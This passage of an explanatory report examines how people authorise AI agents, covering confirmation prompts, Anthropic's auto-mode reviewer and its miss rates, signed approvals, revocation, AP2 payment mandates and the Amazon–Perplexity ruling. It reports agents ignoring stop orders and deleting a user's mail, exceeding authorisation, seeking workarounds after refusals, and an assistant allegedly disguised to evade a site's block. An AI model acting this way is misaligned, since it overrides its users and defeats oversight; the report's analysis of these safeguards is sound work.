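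| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better prompts helped, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse in everyday use, where unsafe requests are rarer and people have less reason to be suspicious.

### An agent that didn't stop

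A confirmation prompt is useless if the agent doesn't wait for the answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident reported by Fast Company earlier that year. An AI safety director at Meta told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

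Allowing the agent to read and sort her mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss, provided the mail service enforced that limit. If she wanted the agent to delete some messages, software outside the model could have held each deletion until she approved it. Telling the agent to stop relied on the same model that had already failed to follow her instructions, so she needed a way to cut off the agent's access at the mail service.

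A refusal may not be final either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request, so Ruth may have to refuse the same result several times. If the agent has already narrowed the choices, she may have formal authority over the decision but little real authority.

### Letting software approve routine actions

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a second AI model review Claude Code's actions. It introduced this "auto mode" in March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. In October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow.

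Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without review. A second model checks other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return, so that neither those explanations nor text from a hostile web page can influence its decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders anything the first flags. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

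In tests before launch, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

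The reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the 1,053 testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference. In a separate prompt injection test, no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the models themselves provided most of the resistance.

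These results suggest that a software reviewer is safer than a tired person, though not necessarily than a careful one. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When to ask

Whether an agent should ask depends partly on whether the action is reversible, how much harm a mistake would do, how ambiguous the instruction is, and how easily the user can check the result. The table shows these factors for four actions.

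| Action | Reversible? | Cost of a mistake | What may be ambiguous | Ease of checking | When to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | Yes | A few minutes | Tone and content | Easy, by reading the draft | No need to ask |
| Sending it | Rarely | Embarrassment, or a leak | Recipient and attachments | Easy for text, harder for attachments | Before sending, unless a narrow standing grant covers it |
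| Deleting a database | Only with a working backup | Possibly all of a firm's records | Which database, and whether it is in use | Hard to judge from the command | Every time, after confirming the target and the backup |
| Booking a non-refundable flight | No | The fare | Dates, airports and layovers | Easy, on one screen | Once, just before payment |

Drafting and sending an email are parts of the same task, but only sending gives the information to somebody else. Asking for approval before deleting a database may not be enough, because the person approving the command may not know which database it would delete. The agent shouldn't have permission to delete databases unless that is part of its job.

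Ambiguity matters most when an action can't be undone. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode blocks this because the request was vague and the deletion can't be undone.

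Ruth may need more than a yes-or-no choice about the flight. The Singapore Consensus describes two forms of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One lets the person simply confirm, and the other hands control back so the person can change the details. Ruth could use the second to keep the flight but choose a later return.

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the user notices, and c the value of the attention the question takes. If we ignore the harm from wrongly refusing a good action, asking is worthwhile when:

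d × p × L > c

Suppose a $600 flight has a 5% chance of being the wrong one, and Ruth would notice the mistake four times out of five if the agent asked her before booking. Asking saves her an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × $600 = $24 and takes perhaps 50 cents' worth of her attention. If earlier prompts have tired her so much that she notices only 5% of mistakes, the same question saves an average of $1.50. Unnecessary questions about drafts therefore reduce the value of the question about the flight.

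### Reusable rules and predicted choices

An agent can ask less often if users write standing rules. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an AI reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

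The people who set their own rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. The difference between 40% and 54% could be due to chance. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only actions that their tasks didn't require.

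Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and may have been glad of the offer. The experiment also used no real money or data. Still, it shows that "ask" is not a cautious middle setting if people tend to approve whatever the assistant asks to do. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

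Rules can also be too broad. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of those rules in effect allowed any code to run. Even a strict rule can fail if software misclassifies a tool. When Yan tested an AI classifier, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

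An agent could also predict the user's answer. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 200 people on which data they would let an assistant share in different situations. Their system combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people, and predicted 85.1% of choices correctly. It was right 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where its confidence was highest, but the user would still have to decide the other requests.

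When the system had no earlier answers from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%. Participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a system that always predicted yes would have scored 69%. The test included only answers of "always share" or "never share", leaving out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which may be harder to predict.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. The system predicted refusal for 14.8% of the choices to share, which would lead to an unnecessary question or an unfinished task. It predicted consent for 15.2% of the refusals, and acting on those predictions would disclose data that nobody could take back. Sharing a passport number should therefore require more confidence than sharing a taste in films. Even accurate predictions can repeat people's mistakes, since 97% of participants shared data that the task didn't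 need at least once.

### Tying an approval to an exact action

An approval gives little protection if the agent can change the action afterwards. Ruth might approve a $40 deposit, for example, and the agent might then pay $400 or send the money to somebody else. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol to prevent this:

1. The agent proposes an operation in a standard form, such as paying $40 to a named practice.
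2. Ruth reviews it on her own device. If she agrees, the device signs a digital fingerprint of that exact operation, along with a fresh value that prevents anyone from reusing the approval.
3. A separate program, the custodian, checks that the signature matches the operation. The custodian can use Ruth's password or payment key, but the agent never receives it.
4. The custodian carries out the operation and returns only the result to the agent.

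If the agent changes the amount or the payee, the fingerprint no longer matches and the custodian refuses. European payment rules already require something similar called dynamic linking, which ties the code that confirms an online payment to that payment's amount and payee.

The approval has to cover every detail that matters. If it names only `report.csv`, the agent could replace the contents before sending the file. Hossain and colleagues therefore want the system to show the exact action and check again if its details change. Even then, Ruth may sign something she has misunderstood. Signing every operation would also bring back approval fatigue, so signed approval works best for a few important actions.

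### Expiry and revocation

Ruth may also withdraw her approval after giving it. Suppose she approves an email telling her dentist that she is leaving the practice, the agent queues it for nine the next morning, and she changes her mind before it goes out. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed.

| Where the message is | What withdrawing the approval does |
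|---|---|
| In the agent's queue | Stops it, if the system checks the approval again just before sending |
| With the mail service, scheduled for nine | Stops it only if the service can cancel it and receives the request in time |
| Submitted, but with no confirmation | Prevents another attempt, but doesn't show whether the first one worked |
| In the dentist's inbox | Nothing, although Ruth can send a correction |

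Cancelling the agent's token would not stop a message that the mail service has already accepted. Ruth could also have set the approval to expire at 9.15, so that if the agent's server failed until noon, the message would not go out late. Expiry needs no further action from her, but it can cut off work she still wants. Revocation lets her stop the agent sooner, as long as the withdrawal reaches every system that needs to act on it.

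Withdrawing an agent's access to data doesn't delete the copies it has already made. If Ruth withdraws access to her insurance documents, the insurer can refuse new requests, but the agent may still have her policy in its memory. The system has to delete that copy or block its use. If the agent has sent the policy to a dental practice, revoking the agent's access won't remove the policy from the practice's files.

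Retries are difficult when the agent doesn't know whether its first attempt worked. Suppose it pays the $40 deposit and the connection fails before the practice replies. If it pays again, Ruth may pay $80 in total. A common safeguard is to give both attempts the same identifier, so the practice can recognise the second as a duplicate. But an AI agent may change its plan after the failure and, for example, pay through a different booking site, which wouldn't recognise the identifier. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the unresolved request and treating the money as possibly spent until the service confirms what happened. If Ruth withdraws her approval in the meantime, the agent must not retry, but its system should still be able to find out whether the first payment went through.

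Stopping work halfway can also cause harm. If the agent has cancelled Ruth's old appointment but not yet booked the new one, revoking its access leaves her with neither. She may need a choice between stopping at once and letting the agent finish or undo the current step. Some effects can't be undone, because the practice will still have the information it received about her even if it refunds her deposit.

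Users don't always have a clear way to withdraw authority. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not use the app to revoke the agent's access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it if the user reopened them. Of the 21 research systems in their survey, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

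A withdrawal can also fail when grants overlap, as *AC4A* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access, acknowledges. If Ruth lets the agent read her October calendar and separately lets it read the whole year's, it can still read October's after she withdraws the October permission. The screen where she withdraws a permission should therefore also show what the agent can still do.

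## Authority to spend money

When Ruth pays online with her card, the shop and her bank assume that a person looked at the order and decided to buy it. Her bank may ask her to confirm with a code or a fingerprint, and if she later disputes the charge, the outcome will depend largely on whether she made it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* points out that agents break this assumption. If an agent enters Ruth's card number, the shop can't tell whether she authorised that purchase or whether the agent understood what she wanted. If the order is wrong, it is unclear whether Ruth, the provider, the shop or a payment company is responsible.

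Some payment companies propose giving the agent a mandate, a digitally signed record of what its user has authorised it to buy or pay, which the shop and the payment companies can check. Others keep the user's limits at the card network or in a digital wallet, which refuses any payment over those limits.

### Who checks a mandate

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, with new rules for purchases made while the user is away, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its work on replacing passwords. The alliance is now developing standards for payments by agents. Version 0.2 was still the published version in August.

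AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. One company can fill several of them, and a card network may also check the payment.

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, puts the order together and completes the purchase | Ruth's assistant |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what she is about to authorise and obtains her consent | A confirmation screen on her phone |
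| Credential provider | Checks that the agent may use a means of payment, then releases it | Her digital wallet |
| Merchant | Sets the price and checks that the agent may buy these items | A ticket site |
| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment after checking that it belongs to this order | The ticket site's card processor |

The trusted surface must not use a language model. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the agent controlled the confirmation screen, a hostile web page could lead it to show Ruth one order and get her signature on another. Ordinary software must therefore display the mandate and collect her consent. It must also carry out all the checks, even if the merchant uses its own AI agent to talk to customers.

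Ruth can sign with a credential issued by an outside body, such as her bank. Alternatively, the agent's provider can show her the mandate on its own trusted surface and sign with the provider's key once she agrees. This is simpler for Ruth, but the merchant has to trust each provider to sign only what its users have approved. The specification requires the provider to keep its key where the agent can't reach it.

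### Checkout and payment mandates

A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A payment mandate authorises the payment, including the amount, the payee and the card, and the agent shows it to the companies that handle the money. Ruth's wallet therefore doesn't need data on which concert she is going to. Both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed order, so a thief can't use the payment mandate to pay for something else.

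Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions that a later order has to meet, and a closed mandate covers one final order. The open form does roughly the same job as the intent mandate in the 2025 version of AP2, which was for the user's wishes. The closed form does roughly the same job as that version's cart mandate, which was for a specific basket.

If Ruth is present when the agent is ready to pay, she sees the final order on the trusted surface and signs closed mandates herself. This is much like an ordinary online purchase, and according to the specification, an ordinary checkout can often replace it. If she will be absent, she signs open mandates in advance. The agent later signs closed mandates for the order it has found and presents them together with her open mandates.

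### Two concert tickets by Friday

Suppose Ruth wants to go to a sold-out concert in Dublin. The ticket site puts returned tickets on sale at unpredictable times, and they sell within minutes. On Monday she tells her assistant to buy two tickets, for at most €120 in total, by Friday. The assistant has to repeat back its interpretation of her request. She then confirms with her fingerprint on the trusted surface, and this signs two open mandates.

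| Condition | Mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard tickets and nothing else | Checkout | Merchant |
| Only from this ticket site | Both | Merchant and credential provider |
| At most €120 in total | Payment | Credential provider |
| Only with the card Ruth chose | Payment | Credential provider |
| Before the end of Friday | Both | Merchant and credential provider |
| Only her assistant may use the mandate | Both | Merchant and credential provider |

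The order has to match the list of items exactly. If the site adds a parking pass, the merchant's check should fail even if the total is still under €120.

A simplified version of the open payment mandate looks like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 12000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
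      "allowed": ["the ticket site"] },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payment_instruments",
      "allowed": ["Ruth's card"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "fingerprint of the open checkout mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": "the assistant's public key",
  "exp": 1797033600
}
```

The `cnf` field contains a public key, which ties the mandate to the assistant because only the assistant has the matching private key. The `exp` field is midnight at the end of Friday 11 December 2026. The limit of €120 is written as 12,000 because AP2 counts in cents. This is easy to get wrong, and one of the documentation's own examples gives a limit of 100.50 where its definition calls for a whole number of cents. A developer who wrote 120 would limit Ruth's assistant to €1.20, while software that read 12,000 as euros would let it spend a hundred times what she intended.

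Ruth's limit appears only in the payment mandate, which helps keep it from the merchant. But the payment token can carry the mandate through the merchant to its processor, so a merchant that processes its own payments would see the limit.

On Thursday afternoon, while Ruth is at work, two tickets appear at €58 each:

1. The assistant puts them in a basket, and the ticket site signs the order, which fixes the items and the price of €116.
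2. The assistant signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this order. Each contains the order's fingerprint and a second fingerprint that links it to the open mandate Ruth signed.
3. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks both signatures, the expiry date, and whether the amount, payee and card meet Ruth's conditions. It then releases a payment token for this purchase.
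4. The ticket site receives the token and the open and closed checkout mandates. It checks the signatures and expiry, confirms that the order hasn't changed, and compares the items with Ruth's list.
5. The processor checks that the token and the order belong together, and takes the payment.
6. The ticket site and the processor send back signed receipts.

The table compares this purchase with three others the assistant might attempt. Each starts with mandates it has not yet used.

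| Attempt | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Two standard tickets for €116 on Thursday | The purchase goes through. |
| Over the price | Two standard tickets for €130 on Thursday | The credential provider refuses to release a token and returns a signed rejection receipt. |
| Too late | Two standard tickets for €110 on Saturday morning | The credential provider refuses because the mandate has expired. |
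| Permitted but unwanted | Two standard tickets for €96 on Wednesday, ten rows apart and one of them behind a pillar | The purchase goes through. |

The two refusals don't depend on the assistant behaving well. A hostile web page might convince it that Ruth would pay €130, but the credential provider would still apply the limit she signed.

The Wednesday purchase passes every check because the mandates don't specify where the seats must be. AP2 is designed only to limit the damage when an agent chooses badly or falls for a malicious product. Here Ruth can lose at most €120.

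A more detailed mandate might have helped her avoid the seat behind the pillar. If the site lists restricted-view seats as a separate product, she can leave them off her list of acceptable items. But version 0.2 defines only two kinds of condition for a checkout: a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items. The documentation gives the example of someone who wants concert tickets close to the main stage. Neither condition can express "close" unless the user or the agent can list the suitable products in advance.

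Companies can define their own conditions, such as "seats together", but a merchant that doesn't recognise a condition has to treat it as failed. It can then return an error called `unresolved_constraint`, and the assistant can ask Ruth to approve the final order herself. A merchant can also require her to step in if her request doesn't name a specific product. These safeguards prevent a merchant from ignoring what she asked for, but somebody else may buy the tickets before she answers.

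### Using the same mandate twice

Suppose Ruth had approved two ticket sites, and both put tickets on sale at the same moment. The assistant could sign one order for €116 and another for €110. Each order would meet her conditions, and neither site would have access to the other's order. Ruth would end up with four tickets and a bill for €226.

To prevent this, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. After the refusal at €130, for example, the assistant would have a rejection receipt and could try a cheaper pair. It would have no such receipt after a successful purchase, so it would have to stop.

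This rule depends more on the agent than the price limit does. The documentation suggests having ordinary software control the assistant's signing key and keep the receipts where the language model can't alter them. Credential providers and card networks may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If a receipt goes missing, the assistant has to wait, even if it sees other tickets selling.

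For regular purchases, a user can sign a mandate that the agent may use repeatedly. AP2 lets her set how often and how many times the agent may use it, and she can add a total budget. A mandate for up to €120 a month for a year would allow €1,440 in total, unless she also set a lower budget, such as €1,000. Whoever checks the budget has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent.

### What AP2 leaves out

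The specification doesn't cover how the agent turns a request into a mandate. If Ruth says "Friday" and the assistant wrongly thinks she means the Friday of the concert, the mandate will contain that mistake, and she can catch it only by reading the trusted surface carefully before she signs.

The specification also doesn't set out a procedure for disputes. It explains how to check that the mandates and receipts match, so that they can serve as evidence of what each party saw. It doesn't cover how long companies must keep them, how to retrieve them or who should decide disputes. Even good evidence may not help Ruth. For the seats behind the pillar, the records would show that she authorised two standard tickets and that the site supplied them. Whether she, the provider or somebody else should bear the loss is a legal question.

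AP2 also has no rules for delegation between agents, such as Ruth's assistant passing the search to a specialist ticket agent. According to the specification, mandates could support this in principle.

Ruth may also change her mind on Wednesday. The AP2 documentation recommends that agents notify users of activity and let them manage active mandates, but it does not specify how a cancellation would reach the wallet or the ticket site. It therefore recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish the task. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment services, and the documentation reports no results from real purchases.

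### Limits at the card network

Card networks already approve or refuse payments as they happen, so they can limit an agent's spending without asking every merchant to read mandates. In June, Visa (2026) announced that it would bring its payment network to OpenAI's products. It described replacing card numbers with tokens that work only for particular agents and uses. Users would be able to set spending limits, restrict the kinds of merchant an agent can pay and require approval for payments above a threshold. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI would be responsible for the agents' browsing and buying, and Visa for authorising payments and watching for fraud.

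The announcement described infrastructure more than a finished product. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that neither company yet knew exactly what users would see, and that OpenAI's coding agents might eventually buy computing services by themselves, within limits their users had set.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in 2025, also gives agents tokens in place of card numbers. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework for signed records of what the user wants, to the FIDO Alliance at the same time as Google contributed AP2. The FIDO Alliance plans to draw on both, so the card networks may eventually check mandates as well as enforce their own limits.

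None of the limits Visa named refers to the goods themselves. If Ruth capped her assistant's spending at €120 and restricted it to ticket sellers, the network would refuse the €130 order but not a €100 order for two tickets to the wrong concert. A merchant using AP2 should reject the €100 order, but Visa's limits don't depend on the merchant checking anything.

### OpenAI's two attempts

OpenAI first let people buy things through ChatGPT in September 2025, with a feature called Instant Checkout. Users had to agree explicitly to each step, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* also limits each payment token to a single use, a maximum amount and a set expiry time.

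Axios, citing The Information, reported that Instant Checkout had limited adoption and that OpenAI later scaled it back. According to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), by March OpenAI had instead introduced a new way to find and compare products. These reports don't show whether people disliked approving each step, found too few shops, or preferred to buy elsewhere, so the episode is weak evidence about how much authority users want to give an agent.

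On 13 November 2026 OpenAI tried again with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and lets agents pay without access to the user's actual card details. It is available at first to US adults with a ChatGPT Pro subscription and an eligible card, who use it through OpenAI's personal agents, called "dots".

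*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a user authorizes an agent's purchases. She adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Her approval creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real ones. She keeps her card's usual protection in eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

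The tokens work with merchants' existing checkouts (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*), although a site's fraud filters may still block the agent. AP2's absent mode requires more from merchants, because each has to sign its orders and check mandates, or pay another company to do so.

The three arrangements would treat Ruth's tickets differently. The table assumes that she has set a €120 limit with Visa and that no purchase is large enough to need her approval there.

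| What the assistant finds | AP2 with Ruth absent | Visa's limits, as described in June | ChatGPT Wallet at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right tickets for €116, while Ruth is asleep | Buys them | Buys them | Waits for her approval, and may lose them |
| The right tickets for €130 | Refused | Refused | Ruth sees the price and decides |
| Tickets to the wrong concert for €100 | Refused | Allowed | Ruth can refuse if she notices |
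| Seats behind a pillar for €96 | Allowed | Allowed | Ruth can refuse if the order shows where the seats are |

Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents make purchases without approving each one, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

### Approving the purchase or the instruction

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that users should approve an instruction and let the agent make purchases that fit it. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent".

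Ruth's example supports this view. She wants an agent because she can't watch the ticket site all day, and the agent is much less useful if it has to reach her before it can pay. People who approve many requests also tend to stop reading them, as the tests of Claude Code users showed.

But Wagman's own example shows how much an instruction can leave out. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. If the user had been shown each booking for approval, they would have had a good chance of noticing the wrong weekend and perhaps some chance of noticing the missing bags. They would have been less likely to notice how far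 the hotel was from the beach, unless they looked at a map.

Wagman's answer is a more informative mandate, which would record the user's priorities and acceptable trade-offs as well as the price and dates. Merchants and payment companies would be able to verify the relevant parts. AP2's rule on unrecognised conditions shows how hard this would be in practice. A ticket site can check that an order contains two tickets, but it can't check "somewhere we'd enjoy sitting" unless everyone agrees on what that means.

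Ellis and Huang's experiment on written instructions and Yan's on advance rules are also reasons for caution. Both suggest that people give up some control when they approve an instruction rather than the purchase itself, though neither involved real shopping.

Approval fatigue may also be less of a problem for shopping than for programming. A programmer can face dozens of approval requests in one session, many of them hard to interpret. Most people make far fewer purchases, and a price, a date and a product name are easier to check than a computer command. This difference would shrink if agents made many small purchases that people now don't bother with.

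Users can combine methods. One condition Wagman suggests for a mandate, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", requires approval at the moment of purchase. Visa's approval threshold would similarly let an agent make small purchases alone and ask about large ones.

The earlier calculation of when an agent should ask can be extended to purchases that won't wait. Asking Ruth is worthwhile when:

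d × p × L > c + s × V

As before, the left side is the average loss that asking prevents, and c is the cost of her attention. The new terms are s, the chance that the goods sell out before she answers, and V, their value to her minus their price.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the €116 tickets are the wrong ones and so worthless to her, and that she would notice the mistake four times out of five if asked. Asking then saves her an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × €116 = €4.64. Suppose also that the tickets are worth €40 more to her than their price, and that there is a 30% chance of losing them while the assistant waits for her to come out of a meeting. Asking then costs her an average of 0.3 × €40 = €12, plus perhaps 50 cents' worth of attention, so she should let the assistant buy them without asking. If the concert had plenty of tickets left, the chance of losing them would be close to zero,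 and asking would be well worth it.

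## When the user says yes and the website says no

Mandates and payment tokens are useful only if the shop will deal with an agent. Suppose Ruth has an account on a ticket site whose terms ban AI agents. She is allowed to buy tickets there herself, and she has told her assistant to buy two. Is her permission enough, or does the assistant also need the site's?

A US federal appeals court first ruled on a question like this in August 2026, in a case between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company known for its search engine. The court sided with Perplexity at that stage, but it did not decide that a website has to let agents in, and it did not protect users from whatever action the website's terms allow.

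### How the Comet assistant shops

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A customer signs in to Amazon through Comet, as she would in any browser, and asks the Assistant to buy something. The court's description, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds Perplexity agentic Assistant did not likely* (2026), and the account in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* give the steps:

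1. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser is showing on the customer's computer.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.
4. The customer's computer carries out the instructions and communicates with Amazon.

Amazon objected that Perplexity did not identify the Assistant as an AI agent. Browsers send each site a user-agent string, a short line of text that normally names the browser. Perplexity chose not to use this string to reveal that an AI agent was active. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and blocked the Assistant for a time. It alleges that Perplexity then disguised the Assistant to get past the block.

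Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA carries criminal penalties but also lets victims sue. As Cooley explains, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and so obtained information from a protected computer. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

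On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win, because the Assistant entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, told it to destroy the data it had obtained there. Chesney refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The appeals court paused the order on 17 March, before it took effect.

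### A visitor or a tool

Amazon's argument treats the agent as a visitor:

1. The Assistant opens pages and clicks buttons under Perplexity's control.
2. Perplexity therefore enters Amazon's computers, using the customer's login.
3. Anyone who enters a company's private computers needs the company's permission as well as the customer's.
4. Amazon has expressly refused Perplexity permission.
5. Perplexity therefore enters without authorisation.

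The requirement for both permissions comes from the same appeals court's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a rival social network, and Facebook users had let it into their accounts. The court held that Power also needed permission from Facebook, which stored the users' data on its servers, and that Facebook had withdrawn that permission. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to fetch jewellery from a safe deposit box, then turns up at the bank with a shotgun. The bank doesn't have to let that person in just because the friend gave permission.

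Perplexity's argument treats the agent as the customer's tool:

1. Amazon lets its customers sign in and shop.
2. A customer tells the Assistant what to do, and her own computer communicates with Amazon.
3. Perplexity exchanges only screenshots and instructions with that computer.
4. The customer is therefore the one who enters Amazon's site, and she has permission to be there.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout without anyone considering Apple the shopper. But the Assistant may also choose the product, which Safari doesn't do. Perplexity denied that it was a visitor to Amazon's site, so it could accept that visitors need Amazon's permission and still win.

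### Why "access" decided the appeal

On 4 August 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction. They took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and reasoned that only a person or an organisation can do this because the CFAA applies to "whoever" does it. They wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the customer accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

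This reasoning is not enough by itself, because Perplexity is a company, and companies can break the CFAA. A company that sent a robot into a warehouse could hardly argue that only a tool had gone in. The judges also relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. They said this made the case different from *Power Ventures*, where, as Cooley explains, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. They also noted that the *Power Ventures* court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had spent most of its analysis on authorisation.

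The judges were also cautious because courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and Amazon's reading might make a customer who asked an agent to shop guilty of helping it commit a crime. They rejected the California claim too. California's law defines access more broadly, but they held that it still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

Amazon also failed to persuade the judges that it would suffer serious harm without the injunction. It claimed that the Assistant might miss the best price or product, but they found this argument weak and abstract, and its evidence on cybersecurity did not convince them. Bristows' *Agentic AI* raises the question of whether they would have taken the security risk more seriously if the hearing had taken place after OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

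The opinion is narrow. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs), or whether a provider with more control over its agent would itself be gaining access. HaystackID adds that they did not consider a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, because Amazon had not pressed it on appeal.

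They also never reached the question of authorisation, on which both sides have arguments. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to search a licence-plate database, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy only limited his purpose. Liability depends on whether the user is allowed access. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that failing to identify an agent is likewise a breach of website terms, which *Van Buren* does not treat as hacking. Amazon can answer that the sergeant had his own login, while Perplexity relied on other people's. The Supreme Court also left open whether only technical barriers count as limits on access, and Amazon had put up a technical barrier.

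### Amazon turns to its terms

On 18 August Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the court's judges. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that the petition gives the example of a customer who tells the Assistant to "order paper towels" without mentioning a shop. The Assistant may then choose Amazon, sign in with the customer's saved login and make a purchase. Amazon argues that this customer never chose to visit its store, so she can't be the one who accessed it.

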